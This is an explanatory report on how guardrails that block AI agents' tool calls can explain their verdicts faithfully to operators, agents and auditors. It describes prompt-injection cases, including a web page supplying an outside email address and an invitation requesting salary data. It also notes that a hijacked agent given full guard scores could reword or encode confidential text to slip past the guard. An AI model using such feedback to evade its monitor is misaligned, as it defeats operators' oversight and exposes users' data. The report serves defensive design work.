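# Explaining why a guardrail blocked an AI agent's tool call, and checking that the explanation is true

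## What a blocked tool call is and what explaining it means

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions as well as writing text. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) lists its parts: the model, a system prompt that sets its role, a set of tools with descriptions in plain language, and ordinary code that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results. A tool call is one of these requests, such as to read a file or send an email, together with its arguments, which for an email include the recipient and the text. Some tools only retrieve data, but others change something outside the program, and some of those actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

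A guardrail, or guard, is a component that inspects a tool call after the model proposes it and before the surrounding code runs it. The guard's decision is called the verdict. Naik, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Guardian Agent Bench*, describe a loop in which the guard receives the agent's current plan, the proposed call and its arguments. If the call has a fault, the guard returns a short message about it, and the agent revises its plan and tries again. When the agent runs out of retries, the guard blocks the call permanently and sends a person an alert with the history of the exchange. That person, the operator, has to uphold the block, override it, correct the guard or investigate, and each choice depends on knowing why the guard stopped the call.

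Most theory about how to explain a guard's decision comes from research on text classifiers and other predictive models. It carries over by analogy, and few researchers have tested it directly on guards.

### An email stopped before sending

A user asks an agent to summarise a confidential report and email the summary to the project team. The agent reads the report, then a web page, and then proposes a call to the send_email tool. The recipient is an outside address that appears on the web page. The guard blocks the call, so no email is sent.

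The call has three inputs: the address, which comes from the web page; the body, which the agent drew from the report; and the user's request, which named the project team as the recipient. For every argument, Sequeira and Iqbal record the source and whether the agent copied the value word for word, derived it or made it up. In the example, the agent copied the address and derived the body. Sequeira and Iqbal acknowledge that the agent itself reports these facts, so a hijacked agent could report them wrongly.

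*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a very similar case. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and the text of one invitation asks for salary information to be sent to an outside address. The agent proposes to look up the salary and then email it, and the guard refuses both calls. That user had asked only for a summary, so sending any email was outside the task. In this report's case, the user did ask for an email and the agent picked the right tool, so if anything is wrong, it is the recipient. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls this type of error parameter-level misalignment and distinguishes it from choosing the wrong tool and from misreading the request.

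A guard's position in the software determines which of the three inputs it can use. Surapani and colleagues consider how guards at several positions would handle their trace. A wrapper around the email tool receives the recipient, so it can refuse outside addresses, but it has no record of where the address came from. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid credential and an outside address, so it must either refuse all such mail or let this message through. Only a guard with access to the record of the whole session can block a call because its address came from untrusted content. The same limits apply to the explanation. If the wrapper blocked the email, the reason cannot be that the address came from a web page, even if that is true.

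### Four kinds of guard

Some guards check each call against rules that a person wrote in advance. A rule for the example might forbid send_email to any address outside the company's domain. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes a guard with 170 rules. Its output must list the identifiers of the rules that fired, which provides part of the explanation along with the verdict. Because rules match the form of a call, they can miss a forbidden call that is written differently. Yang gives the example of a delete command hidden behind a shell variable, and adds a component that undoes nine kinds of disguise before matching.

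A trained classifier replaces the list with a model fitted to labelled examples. The well-known classifiers Llama Guard and ShieldGemma sort chat text into fixed categories of harm, and *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) points out that they treat safety as a property of text in isolation. *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026) instead classifies tool calls, using a small language model fine-tuned on 273 labelled examples of calls to block or allow. The model contains fitted numbers rather than rules, so nobody can quote a rule to explain a block. When that system stops a call, the agent receives a notice ending "The requested operation is not permitted in this governed session", which restates the verdict without giving a reason.

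Other guards ask a general-purpose language model to decide, and the model may reason at some length first. The guard in *OSGuard* (2026) receives the user's instruction, the current state of the interface and the candidate action. It answers "allowed", "unrelated" or "unsafe", and when it blocks an action it also returns a brief written reason. For the email, the written reason might be "the recipient is not a member of the project team". A language model can produce a plausible reason that played no part in its verdict, so a written reason may not explain why the guard blocked the call, even if it looks like a complete explanation.

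The remaining kind computes a score over a session graph, in which the nodes are requests, data and tool calls and the edges show what fed into what. Harm can come from a combination of ordinary steps, such as reading a report and then sending mail, and a guard that looks only at the current call can miss the link between them, as the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) observes. *G-CARB* (Yu, Partovi Nia and colleagues, 2026) draws an edge from an earlier record to a later call when the two share an object identifier, when the call declares the record as an input, or when exact content from the record recurs in the call. If a path runs from a private source to an outgoing call, the guard checks the records on that path for a list of yes-or-no features and adds up a fixed weight for each feature it finds. It stops the agent when the sum exceeds a threshold, which the developers set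 by replaying logged sessions. Other designs replace the fixed sum with a graph neural network, a model that scores a graph by repeatedly passing numerical messages along its edges.

Real guards often combine these kinds. Agent-Sentry starts with a classifier over features of the graph, which can allow a call, block it or leave it undecided. It checks undecided calls against a list of known argument values from trusted sources, and sends any call the list does not clear to a language model for a final decision. The list can only allow a call or pass it on, so every block comes from the classifier or the language model. An operator who is told only that the address "was not on the list" knows why the call went to the language model, but still doesn't know why the model blocked it.

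### Three questions that one message blurs

*From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (2026) contains a message template for telling an agent, after a block, that the guard has flagged its call as "potentially harmful, unsafe, or misaligned with the user's original task". The phrase mixes a prediction about consequences with a judgement on the agent's conduct, and leaves out what the guard found. An operator who reads a similar message has to separate three questions.

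Explaining why the guard blocked the call means identifying what in the guard's own computation led to the block, such as a rule that matched, a feature that added to a score, or a passage that influenced a language model's decision. In the example, the reason might be that the recipient's domain is missing from a list of permitted domains. Someone with access to the guard can check this kind of explanation by running the guard again on an altered call.

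Why the agent proposed the call is a separate question, because the agent and the guard are different programs. The web page may have carried a prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to redirect an agent that reads it. Or the page may have innocently listed the address as a contact for the project, and the agent mistook it for the team's. Yang lists injection, over-eager planning, invented details and ambiguous instructions among the causes of unsafe calls, and the guard's verdict can be the same for all of them. In the calendar trace of Surapani and colleagues, the two refusals rest on the limits of the user's task and on the source of the arguments, and neither depends on recognising the invitation's text as malicious. A notice reading "prompt injection blocked" would therefore give a cause that the guard had not established.

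Whether the block was right depends on what the user wanted and on facts that may appear nowhere in the session. For example, the outside address could belong to a contractor who works on the project. Guards do sometimes block legitimate calls. Sequeira and Iqbal report that Agent-Sentry let through 95.1% of benign runs on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, two test suites for agents under prompt injection, so it stopped about one benign run in twenty. An operator needs an explanation of these mistaken blocks at least as much as of the correct ones.

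### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two qualities of explanations that people tend to confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. The paper is about language-processing models in general, but the distinction fits guards well. A faithful explanation of a block names what determined the verdict, even if the verdict is wrong.

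Suppose the address does belong to a contractor on the team, and the guard blocked the email because a rule forbids recipients whose address came from a web page. The explanation "blocked because the recipient's address came from a web page" is then faithful, even though the block is a mistake. The operator can respond by approving this one email or adding the contractor to a list of exceptions. Now suppose the page did carry an injected instruction, but the guard blocked the email only because the recipient's domain was unfamiliar. The block would be right, but the explanation "the guard detected an attempt to steal the report" would be unfaithful, however convincing. An operator who believed it would expect the guard to catch the next attempt too, even one that sends the report to a familiar domain.

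We therefore cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by whether it sounds right or whether the verdict was right, and Jacovi and Goldberg reject both tests. People who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A method that works only on correct outputs fails when the output is wrong, which is when an operator needs it most. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against inferring faithfulness from better decisions by users. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with it because they could tell from the highlights which outputs were correct, even though none of the highlighted words had influenced the output.

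Some experimental evidence supports this. In *RFEVAL*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) tested twelve open reasoning models on question-answering, coding and similar tasks. After controlling for the model and the task, they found only a weak and statistically insignificant link between accuracy and faithful reasoning, though none of the models was acting as a guard.

A faithful explanation can also be less appealing than an unfaithful one. In Yu and colleagues' scorer, a private record can raise the score even when it is unrelated to the proposed call. Suppose the agent had opened a payroll file earlier in the session for another purpose, and a similar scorer received the whole history instead of the relevant path. Part of the score would come from the payroll file, so a faithful explanation of the block would have to mention it, even though many readers would find the explanation more sensible without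 it.

Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation can be perfectly faithful, because an explanation is shorter than the process it describes and so must leave something out. They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its intended use.

### Necessity, sufficiency and overdetermination

Judging that degree requires comparing the evidence the explanation cites with what the guard does when the evidence changes. Necessity is how much the guard's score falls when the cited evidence is removed. Sufficiency is how well the cited evidence reproduces the score on its own. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*, regard the pair as the basis of every successful explanation, and measures called fidelity build on one or both. *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual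 Explanations* (2020) gives a simple test for each. The necessity test changes only the input in question and counts how often the outcome flips. The sufficiency test holds that input fixed, varies everything else, and counts how often the outcome stays the same.

Suppose a guard's only rule is that no text from a confidential report may go to an outside address. The guard would allow the email if it went to the project team's address instead, or if the body contained public text instead of the summary. The outside address and the confidential text are therefore each necessary for the block, and together they are sufficient. The user's request is neither necessary nor sufficient, because the rule doesn't use it. If the guard instead compared the recipient with the request, a request that named the outside address could lift the block.

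To "remove" the address, the tester has to replace it with something, because an email without a recipient is hardly a tool call at all. The team's address, a random outside address and an address the user typed may all give different answers. Watson and colleagues therefore require testers to state the range of comparison cases before computing either quantity. An explanation that calls the address "necessary" is incomplete unless it says what the address was compared with.

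A block is harder to explain when it is overdetermined, meaning that it would still stand if any one of its reasons were removed. Suppose the guard has two stricter rules, one blocking email to any address that came from a web page and the other blocking any email that contains text from a confidential report. Correcting only the address leaves the call blocked by the rule about confidential text, and replacing only the text leaves it blocked by the rule about web addresses. Someone who tested one input at a time would conclude that neither mattered. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains this problem with a standard case from philosophy, in which two children throw rocks at the same bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so the one-at-a-time test counts neither as a cause.

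Mueller writes about the inner parts of neural networks, and he notes that researchers had not yet documented this exact pattern in large language models, where causes more often add up than duplicate each other. The pattern is easy to produce in rule-based guards. Surapani and colleagues give two reasons for refusing the salary email: the user had never delegated the power to send, and untrusted content may not steer a sensitive action. Either reason looks sufficient by itself. An operator who is told only about the web address will correct it, resubmit the email and be blocked again.

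Mueller also describes a variant in which one cause acts first and hides a backup cause. Guards with several stages work this way. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, the fine-tuned model runs only on calls that the written rules have allowed. When a rule blocks a call, there is no verdict from the model to report, so even a complete list of the rules that fired would not show whether the model would have blocked the call too.

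The thorough remedy is to change inputs in combination. Three inputs have only seven combinations, but twenty have more than a million, so Mueller suggests a search that adds one part at a time as a compromise. It also helps to test in the opposite direction, by putting one suspect input into an otherwise harmless email. The two-rule guard blocks an email with the web address and harmless public text, and it also blocks an email that sends the confidential summary to the project team. Each reason is therefore enough to cause a block by itself, although the test for necessity found neither.

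## Deciding what the operator must be told

An operator may have only a minute to decide whether to uphold a block, override it, correct the guard or investigate. Each choice depends on different facts, so even a complete list of the reasons for the block can be the wrong thing to show.

### What each choice requires

To uphold the block, the operator has to see that this particular email should not go out. Any fault would be a mismatch between what the user asked for and where the email was going. The operator therefore needs the user's request, the recipient's full address and the body text. A summary such as "email to an external contact" would hide any mismatch.

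Overriding the block sends the email, so the operator also needs to know every reason for the block. If the email broke both of the two strict rules, against web addresses and confidential text, an operator who recognises the web address as a contractor's has grounds to set aside the first rule, but still has to decide whether the contractor may see the report. The operator also needs to know what information the guard lacked, because the best ground for an override is a relevant fact that the guard didn't have.

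Correcting the guard affects later calls. The operator has to find the part that caused the mistake, such as a rule, a list of domains, a weight or an instruction to a language model, and estimate what else would get through if it changed. The operator also needs the version of the guard that was running at the time, because a rule edited since then may no longer produce the block.

The operator starts an investigation with the guard's evidence, then looks at the web page, the agent and other sessions. To learn why the agent chose the address, the operator needs a way to open the original page and find the address in it. It also helps to know when the agent read the page, because other agents may have read the same version.

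### Building the decision record

The decision record is the set of facts the system saves about one verdict. The message to the operator can be much shorter than the record, but it can't include anything the system didn't save.

The record should contain the call exactly as the agent proposed it, with every argument in full. If the agent revised the call after feedback, it should also contain each attempt and the verdict on it. Some guards rewrite a call before checking it, as Yang's does when it removes the disguise from a command. The operator then needs both forms, because the rule matched the rewritten one.

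The explanation must also identify what produced the verdict. For a written rule, this means giving its identifier and its wording at the time. For a language model, it means giving the exact model version and the instructions it received. Naik and colleagues, for example, describe their three guards as "lightweight, rule-based guardrails", but all three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a general-purpose language model. An operator who took that description literally would look for a rule to edit but find a model and its instructions.

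Each piece of evidence needs a pointer to its source. If the evidence is that an address came from a web page, a link to the saved page and the line with the address lets the operator check this instead of taking it on trust. The record should also show whether the fact depends on the agent's own report. Pointers also let an alert identify a confidential document without copying its text to everyone who receives alerts.

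If the guard calculates a score, the operator needs the score, the threshold and the breakdown. Suppose the guard in the example adds up fixed weights, as the scorer by Yu and colleagues does. It adds 0.35 if the recipient is outside the company's permitted domains, 0.15 if the address came from a web page, and 0.40 if the body contains text derived from a confidential report. The email scores 0.90, and the guard blocks anything above 0.60. The operator can tell from the score and threshold that the email was well over the limit, but needs the breakdown to see that the web page contributed the least.

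A total risk score can hide how the risk is distributed. *AURA* (Satta Chiris and Mishra, 2025) scores agents' actions from 0 to 100, using a weighted average over dimensions such as privacy and fairness. In its sample settings, the system approves actions below 30, applies safeguards between 30 and 60, and passes anything higher to a person. An action that scores 0.5 on two equally weighted dimensions gets 50, and so does an action that scores 0.9 on one and 0.1 on the other. *AURA* therefore adds a measure of concentration, equal to 200 times the standard deviation, which is 0 for the first action and 80 for the second. But a language model assigns the scores that go into the average, so the operator can check the arithmetic but can't learn from it why the model chose 0.9.

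Some guards produce no numerical score. In *OSGuard*, the model writes a risk level of low, medium or high as part of its answer, and nothing compares that level with a threshold. The record should treat such a level as part of the written reason and leave the score empty.

The record should also give the smallest change that would have let the call pass. The system can find it by rerunning the guard on altered calls. If the agent had sent the same summary to a team address from the company's directory, the score would have been 0.40, and the guard would have allowed it. With public text in place of the summary, the score would have been 0.50, which also passes. But if the user had typed the same outside address, the score would have dropped only to 0.75, so confirming the address with the user would not lift the block. When each of several factors is enough to block a call, the smallest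 change has several parts, and the record has to list them together.

Finally, the operator needs to know what information the guard lacked. The guard in the example has no list of the project's members, so it can't distinguish a contractor from a stranger. The guard in *OSGuard* doesn't receive the earlier steps of the session, so if the agent had already closed the web page, that guard could not determine where the address came from. A designer can write much of this field in advance, because it depends more on the guard's position and inputs than on the particular call. The rest varies from block to block. For example, a document may have been too long for the guard to read in full, or a later check may never have run.

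### Why "this rather than that" suits the operator

The smallest change answers the question of why one thing happened rather than another. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a review of research from philosophy and psychology, Tim Miller concludes that people ask this kind of question, often without stating the alternative, and seldom want all the causes of an event. He calls the event the fact and the alternative the foil. A good answer can be short because it cites only the differences between the two.

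The right explanation for a blocked email depends on what the operator is comparing it with. If they wonder why the guard blocked this email but allowed yesterday's summary to the team, the answer is the recipient. If they are comparing it with a newsletter that went to the same outside address last week, the answer is the confidential text. If they ask why the guard blocked the email instead of holding it for approval, the explanation has to cover the guard's thresholds. The message's designer has to guess which comparison the operator has in mind. A sensible default is the nearest call that would have done what the user asked, which here is sending the same summary to the project team.

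This form suits the operator because the operator's choices are comparisons. They compare blocking the email with sending it when deciding whether to override the guard, and compare the current guard with a changed one when deciding whether to correct it. Miller also found that causes usually make more satisfying explanations than probabilities, which is a reason to put "the recipient is outside the permitted domains" ahead of "0.90".

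Most of the research that Miller reviews concerns explanations between people, and people's satisfaction with an explanation shows only that it is plausible. The system should therefore obtain the contrast by rerunning the guard instead of asking a language model to write one. Even a true contrast shows only what the guard would accept. For example, replacing the summary with public text would get the email through but defeat the user's purpose.

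### Three messages about the same email

A bare refusal might read:

> The guard blocked this email.

The operator learns from the message only that the email wasn't sent, which isn't enough to judge whether the guard was right to block it. They can leave the block in place by default, but they would have to search the logs before making any other choice.

A category label adds a little:

> The guard blocked this email. Category: data exfiltration. Risk: high.

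The label helps operators decide which alerts to open first and who should handle them. It also suggests a theft, although the guard found only an unfamiliar recipient, an address from a web page and confidential text. An operator who believes the label may uphold the block without checking whether the recipient is a contractor. If the operator doubts the label, it gives them nothing to check and doesn't show which part of the guard to correct.

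The full record contains the facts behind the verdict:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Call | send_email to ruiz@northfield.example, with a 180-word summary as the body |
| User's request | Summarise the report and email the summary to the project team |
| Guard | Session scorer, version 3.2, with the permitted-domain list of 1 October |
| Evidence | Recipient's domain is not on the permitted list (0.35); agent copied the address from a web page, link to line 48 (0.15); agent derived the body from the confidential report, link to the report (0.40) |
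| Score | 0.90; the guard blocks above 0.60 |
| Would pass | Same summary to a team address from the company directory (0.40); public text to the same recipient (0.50) |
| Would still fail | Same email if the user typed the address (0.75) |
| Not visible to the guard | Who belongs to the project team; who owns the address |

With this record, the operator can ask the user whether Ruiz works on the project. If not, the operator can uphold the block and open line 48 of the page to see whether it contains a planted instruction or an ordinary contact detail. If Ruiz is a contractor who is allowed to see the report, the operator can override the block for this email.

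The weights also let an operator compare ways to correct the guard, which the category label alone would not allow. Adding northfield.example to the permitted list would remove 0.35 from the score, leaving 0.55, so the email would pass. But the guard would also pass any later email that sends confidential text to any address at that domain, including an address that an attacker planted on a web page. An exception for Ruiz's address alone would be safer.

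| Message | Uphold | Override | Correct the guard | Investigate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare refusal | By default | No | No | By searching the logs |
| Category label | On trust | No | No | With a hint about what to look for |
| Full record | Yes | Yes, after checking the recipient | Yes | Yes |

### What working designs hand over

Of three recent designs, the one by Naik and colleagues comes closest to this. Its guards run in parallel on each proposed call. One checks the arguments, another looks for required tools the agent skipped, and a third looks for redundant or irrelevant calls. Each guard returns a pass or fail with a list of issues, and the system merges the lists into one message to the agent. After two failed retries, the operator receives the full interaction history and all the accumulated feedback.

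For the email, the history would contain the user's request, the web page and the proposed recipient, so the operator could work out where the address came from. But nothing would direct the operator to the source, and finding it in a long session could take a while. Some of the feedback also identifies the change needed to satisfy the guard. Naik and colleagues give the example "Missing required parameter user_id", where the fix is much more obvious than it is for a dubious recipient.

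The failed retries are also informative, because they show which changes to the call did not lift the block. They can't show which change would have, since a successful retry would have prevented the alert. The agent may also change several arguments at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects.

With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the guards turned 30 of 151 failed scenarios into successes and caused 2 of 429 successful ones to fail. Those figures measure whether the agent completed its tasks, not whether the alert helps a person decide. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, also falls back to manual approval.

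In *OSGuard*, the guard sends a short statement of the basis for a block back to the agent but not to an operator. It fills in fields for how the action relates to the task, a brief reason, a risk category and how harm would occur. Recording task relation and harm separately is useful because an action can be off-task but harmless, or on-task but dangerous. No field identifies the evidence or suggests an alternative action that the guard would allow. The benchmark scores only the decision label, so a guard that gave the right label for the wrong reason would lose no points.

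The strongest guard in *OSGuard* labelled 79.9% of single actions correctly. The researchers also ran it alongside an agent on 45 complete tasks. A run ended as a failure after two failed retries, and this happened in two tasks. Without the guard, one of those tasks had ended unsafely and the other in a safe success. Two cases are far too few to estimate an error rate, but an operator alerted to both would have needed to uphold one block and override the other, and the labels alone would not have shown which to override.

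*AgentDoG 1.5* (Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, 2026) describes a dashboard for operators. A program between the agent and the user interface copies each event as it happens, including user inputs, tool calls and their results, and assembles the events into a history. The dashboard displays the events, the history, the guard's verdicts and the delay the guard added. Operators can trace a blocked case back to the events behind it. The other two designs lack these links to sources.

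But that guard inspects the agent's final reply to the user, after the tool calls have run. In the example, the email would already have been sent, and the dashboard would help only with the investigation. The developers chose this position because checking every tool call would slow down long tasks and agent frameworks differ in where they let outside code intervene. The same kind of tracing could serve a guard that checks calls before they run. Even then, a trace shows which events the guard received, and most of them may not have affected its verdict, so the operator couldn't conclude from seeing the web page and the report in the trace that either one determined it.

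The *AgentDoG 1.5* model can also label where the risk entered an unsafe session, how the agent failed and what harm could follow. For the email, these labels might be untrusted web content, failure to verify a recipient and loss of privacy. Separate labels are better than the single label "data exfiltration", because an operator can accept one and dispute another. Each label still needs its own evidence, because it is a model's judgement.

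### What the agent and the auditor should receive

The agent needs less information than the operator because its task is to propose a better call, and it has no authority over the guard. In the example, the message "Ask the user which addresses belong to the project team" would be enough for the agent to resume its task, without the score, the weights or the threshold.

Giving the agent extra detail can do harm, because an attacker who has planted text in the session may control what the agent does next. The full record would show a hijacked agent that text derived from the report adds 0.40, and the agent could then try to reword or encode the summary so that the guard no longer connects it with the report. Quoting the evidence is also risky, because if the web page contains an injected instruction, a message that repeats the passage shows the agent that instruction again.

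An agent that receives too little feedback may repeat the same mistake until it runs out of retries. StepGuard withholds its rationale from the agent, while LeanGuard returns the rule and a hint. Naik and colleagues did not compare their detailed feedback with a bare refusal, so the 30 recovered scenarios don't show how much detail the agent needed. Until someone makes that comparison for a given guard, naming a safe next step seems a better default than describing how to satisfy the guard.

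An auditor reads the record months later to judge whether the guard and the operator acted reasonably at the time. A record that someone pressed an approval button proves little by itself. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the European Commission's Futurium site, describes a clinician who overrides a confident recommendation from an AI system. Six months later, the organisation may have to show what the clinician saw, including the confidence score, the model version and the context.

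For the email, the auditor would need the message as the operator saw it, the operator's choice and the reason for it. The web page may have changed by the time of the audit, so the system has to save a copy when the guard blocks the call. Satta Chiris and Mishra let people edit stored entries and thresholds as well as inspect them. This is convenient for operators, but the system must also log each edit, or an auditor could judge an old block by a new threshold. The auditor also needs a sample of the calls that the guard allowed, because a record of blocked calls doesn't include the attacks that the guard missed.

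### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act makes some of this a legal duty, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. A guard on an office assistant that emails summaries would usually fall outside that class. A guard inside an agent that screens job applicants or assesses credit could fall within it, since Annex III covers such uses (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). *Article 13* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires enough transparency for deployers, the organisations that use a system, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *Article 14* (European Commission, consolidated text) requires that the people who oversee the system can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too readily, interpret its output, override it and stop it. *Article 86* (European Commission, consolidated text) lets a person whom a decision significantly affects,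 such as a rejected applicant, ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, unless the system falls under point 2 of Annex III, which covers critical infrastructure. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which covers products already regulated by EU safety law. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's copy of *Article 86* gives its date as 2 August 2026. However, the amended *Article 113* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also postpones most of the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone can claim under Article 86 before December 2027.

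## Explaining a block made by a rule or a proof

When a guard decides by evaluating written rules, that evaluation can also supply the explanation. It identifies which rules failed, so nobody has to infer the reasons afterwards or search for them by altering the call. The explanation can be exact, but only about the rules and facts the guard used.

### Reading the reason off the failed rules

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, describe a guard whose rules are programs in Lean 4, a language for writing both software and mathematical proofs about it. A rule can be a permit, which makes a type of call allowable in principle, a requirement, which adds a condition, or a forbid, which rules a call out. LeanGuard allows a call only if:

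- at least one permit covers it;
- every requirement that applies to it holds;
- no forbid applies to it;
- the guard can evaluate all of this without an error.

Rules can refer to the session's history as well as the current call. For example, a rule might require that the user confirmed the email's recipient earlier in the session. The guard takes such facts from the application's database and its own log of events. Text in a tool's output never counts as evidence, so a statement on a web page that the user agreed can't satisfy the requirement.

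When LeanGuard denies a call, it returns the identifiers of the failed rules, the supporting evidence, and a hint in plain language. Any one failed condition is enough to block the call, and the denial lists them all, so a block with several sufficient causes is no harder to explain. In one example, a shop's agent follows an injected instruction and tries to charge a price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard denies the call because the customer hasn't confirmed the exchange and the card isn't on the account.

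Sankar and colleagues also proved that, for every possible history, the code evaluating the rules agrees with an independent definition of what the rules mean. Lean checks this proof once, when someone builds the policy. The proof covers the evaluator in general, so an individual block doesn't come with its own proof.

### What LeanGuard stopped

Sankar and colleagues tested the guard on 278 tasks from τ²-bench, in which an agent serves simulated customers of a shop, an airline and a phone company. Five Qwen models attempted every task without a guard, with a guard that said only that the call had not run, and with a guard that also returned the failed rules and the hint. The two guarded conditions produced 1,702 stopped calls:

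| Category | Calls | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization failure | 572 | The customer had not confirmed the action or did not own the record |
| Invalid call | 551 | The agent called a tool on the customer's own phone |
| Wrong order | 411 | The agent acted before identifying the customer |
| Prohibited by policy | 313 | The airline's rules did not allow the cancellation |
| Wrong state | 157 | The agent requested payment of a bill that was not overdue |
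| Technical fault | 72 | The guard's link to the application failed on the precision of a price |

The counts add up to more than 1,702 because one call can fail rules in several categories. In the 72 technical faults, the guard blocked the call because it couldn't complete its check, so it would be false to explain the block by saying the agent broke a rule. LeanGuard records errors separately from failed rules, so a message can show which one caused the block.

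Without the guard, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. With it they carried out none, which follows from the design. Task success was 72.7% without the guard, 68.9% with bare denials, and 70.9% when denials included the failed rules and a hint.

The last two conditions provide the comparison missing from Naik and colleagues' work. The extra detail reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents also met the missing requirement and completed the denied action 48 times instead of 34. The rise in task success could be due to chance (p = 0.13). Only agents read these explanations, so the experiment doesn't show whether the detail helps an operator.

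Lean can also search for a repair to the call and prove that the policy would accept the repaired version. Of the 1,613 calls that the policy itself denied, 252 failed because of an argument's value, and the search found a proved repair for 88 of them, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method, so the operator can be told, with proof, that the policy would have allowed the refund if it had gone there. But the search tries at most 32 candidates, so a repair may exist even when the search finds none. It also ran after the sessions had ended, so the agents never received the repairs.

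For the other 1,361 denials, editing an argument would not have helped. The agent needed a different tool in 534 cases, an earlier step in 298 and the customer's approval in 185. In the remaining 344, the action was already complete or not allowed. A message that names the type of remedy would keep an operator from correcting an address when the agent needs approval.

### A path as the reason

A rule about where data may go needs a different kind of evidence, because the reason for the block is the data's path through the session. In *FAVA* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a language model first reads the task and the available records, and lists the data, actions, obligations and destinations involved. Ordinary code turns this list into a graph whose nodes carry labels such as "secret". A label spreads along the edges to everything derived from the labelled data, unless a trusted step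 such as redaction removes it.

A constraint solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, then tries to grant the permissions the proposed call needs without breaking the policy. If it can't, a second run extracts a counterexample: the node where the violation occurs, the label, the forbidden destination and the path the label travelled.

Suppose the email guard's only rule is that confidential data may not reach an outside recipient, and the log shows that the summary came from the report. The confidential label passes from the report to the summary, and then to the email. This path is called a witness because it is enough to prove the violation. An operator can check it by looking up two steps in the log, without understanding the solver.

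Zhang and colleagues tested FAVA on 801 cases from three sources, and it decided 90.5% of them correctly. It blocked 631 of the 638 cases it should have blocked, but also 69 of the 163 harmless ones. All 69 wrongful blocks came from two sets of tasks written in natural language, where FAVA allowed only 3 of 72 harmless cases. A guard that blocked everything in those two sets would have scored slightly higher, at 87.5% against FAVA's 86.8%. FAVA made no mistakes on the other 225 cases, but for 190 of them the benchmark supplied the evidence of what happened in the session.

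FAVA blocks a call without a witness when the solver finds no forbidden flow but the language model has rated the task as sensitive, dangerous or ambiguous. The faithful explanation is then that the language model gave the task this rating. A message template that always reports a "policy violation" would wrongly present the rating as a finding by the solver.

### Two correct explanations for one email

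The witness shows how the confidential data reached the email, but not which step to change. A cut is a set of edges whose removal breaks every path from the protected data to the forbidden destination. In the email example, there are two cuts of one edge each. Removing the edge from the report to the summary suggests the explanation "the agent based the summary on a confidential report". Removing the edge from the summary to the email suggests "the agent put the summary in an email to an outsider". Both explanations are correct, and the rule gives no reason to prefer either.

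The system therefore has to choose on other grounds. It can first discard changes that are no longer possible, then prefer those that preserve what the user asked for. If several remain, it can choose by a fixed order, so that identical blocks get identical explanations. The second explanation is better by these criteria, because the summary already exists and the user asked for a summary of this report. The message should still show the whole path, so that an operator who thinks the report should never have been summarised can see where that happened.

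Neither cut involves the most obvious remedy, which is to send the summary to the project team. That change leaves both edges in place and makes the destination acceptable. To include it, the system can present the block as a conflict between statements that can't all be true if the email goes out:

| Statement | What would remove the conflict |
|---|---|
| The report is confidential | The report's owner reclassifies it |
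| The summary contains information from the report | The agent writes it from public sources |
| The email contains the summary | The agent leaves the summary out |
| The recipient is outside the company | The agent sends the email to the project team |
| Confidential data may not go to outside recipients | The operator grants an exception, or an administrator changes the rule |

Each statement is necessary for the block, and together they are sufficient. A message could list all five and recommend changing the recipient, because that change completes the user's task. If the email also broke a separate rule against addresses from web pages, there would be a second conflict, so the system should keep searching until it has found every conflict.

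*PACE* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) automates the choice between cuts. Its guard builds a data-flow graph from the session's log and traces paths from protected or untrusted data to the effect of the proposed call. Each edge has a weight, and the guard looks for the cut with the lowest total weight. Edges from earlier calls have infinite weight because the guard can't undo those calls, which rules out cutting the edge from report to summary. The guard can still cut the edges that carry arguments into the email, or block the call by cutting the final edge from the email to its effect.

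Suppose withholding the body has a weight of 2, withholding the address 2 and blocking the call 3. The body comes from protected data and the address from an untrusted page, so the guard would have to withhold both to close every path, for a total weight of 4. It blocks the call instead, because 3 is lower. If blocking also had a weight of 4, PACE would still block, because its fixed order puts the final edge first. The people who deploy the guard set the weights, so another organisation could get a different cut for the same email.

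In practice PACE rarely has this choice. It may blank out an argument only if its deployers have declared that the agent's decision to make the call doesn't depend on that argument, and by default it assumes the decision does. In tests on AgentDyn, PACE proposed a cut in 5,842 of 6,647 recorded calls but never carried out one that edited the call. The tie-break makes its decisions consistent, but a cut that means "block the email" only repeats the verdict, and the operator would learn more from the path and the list of possible changes.

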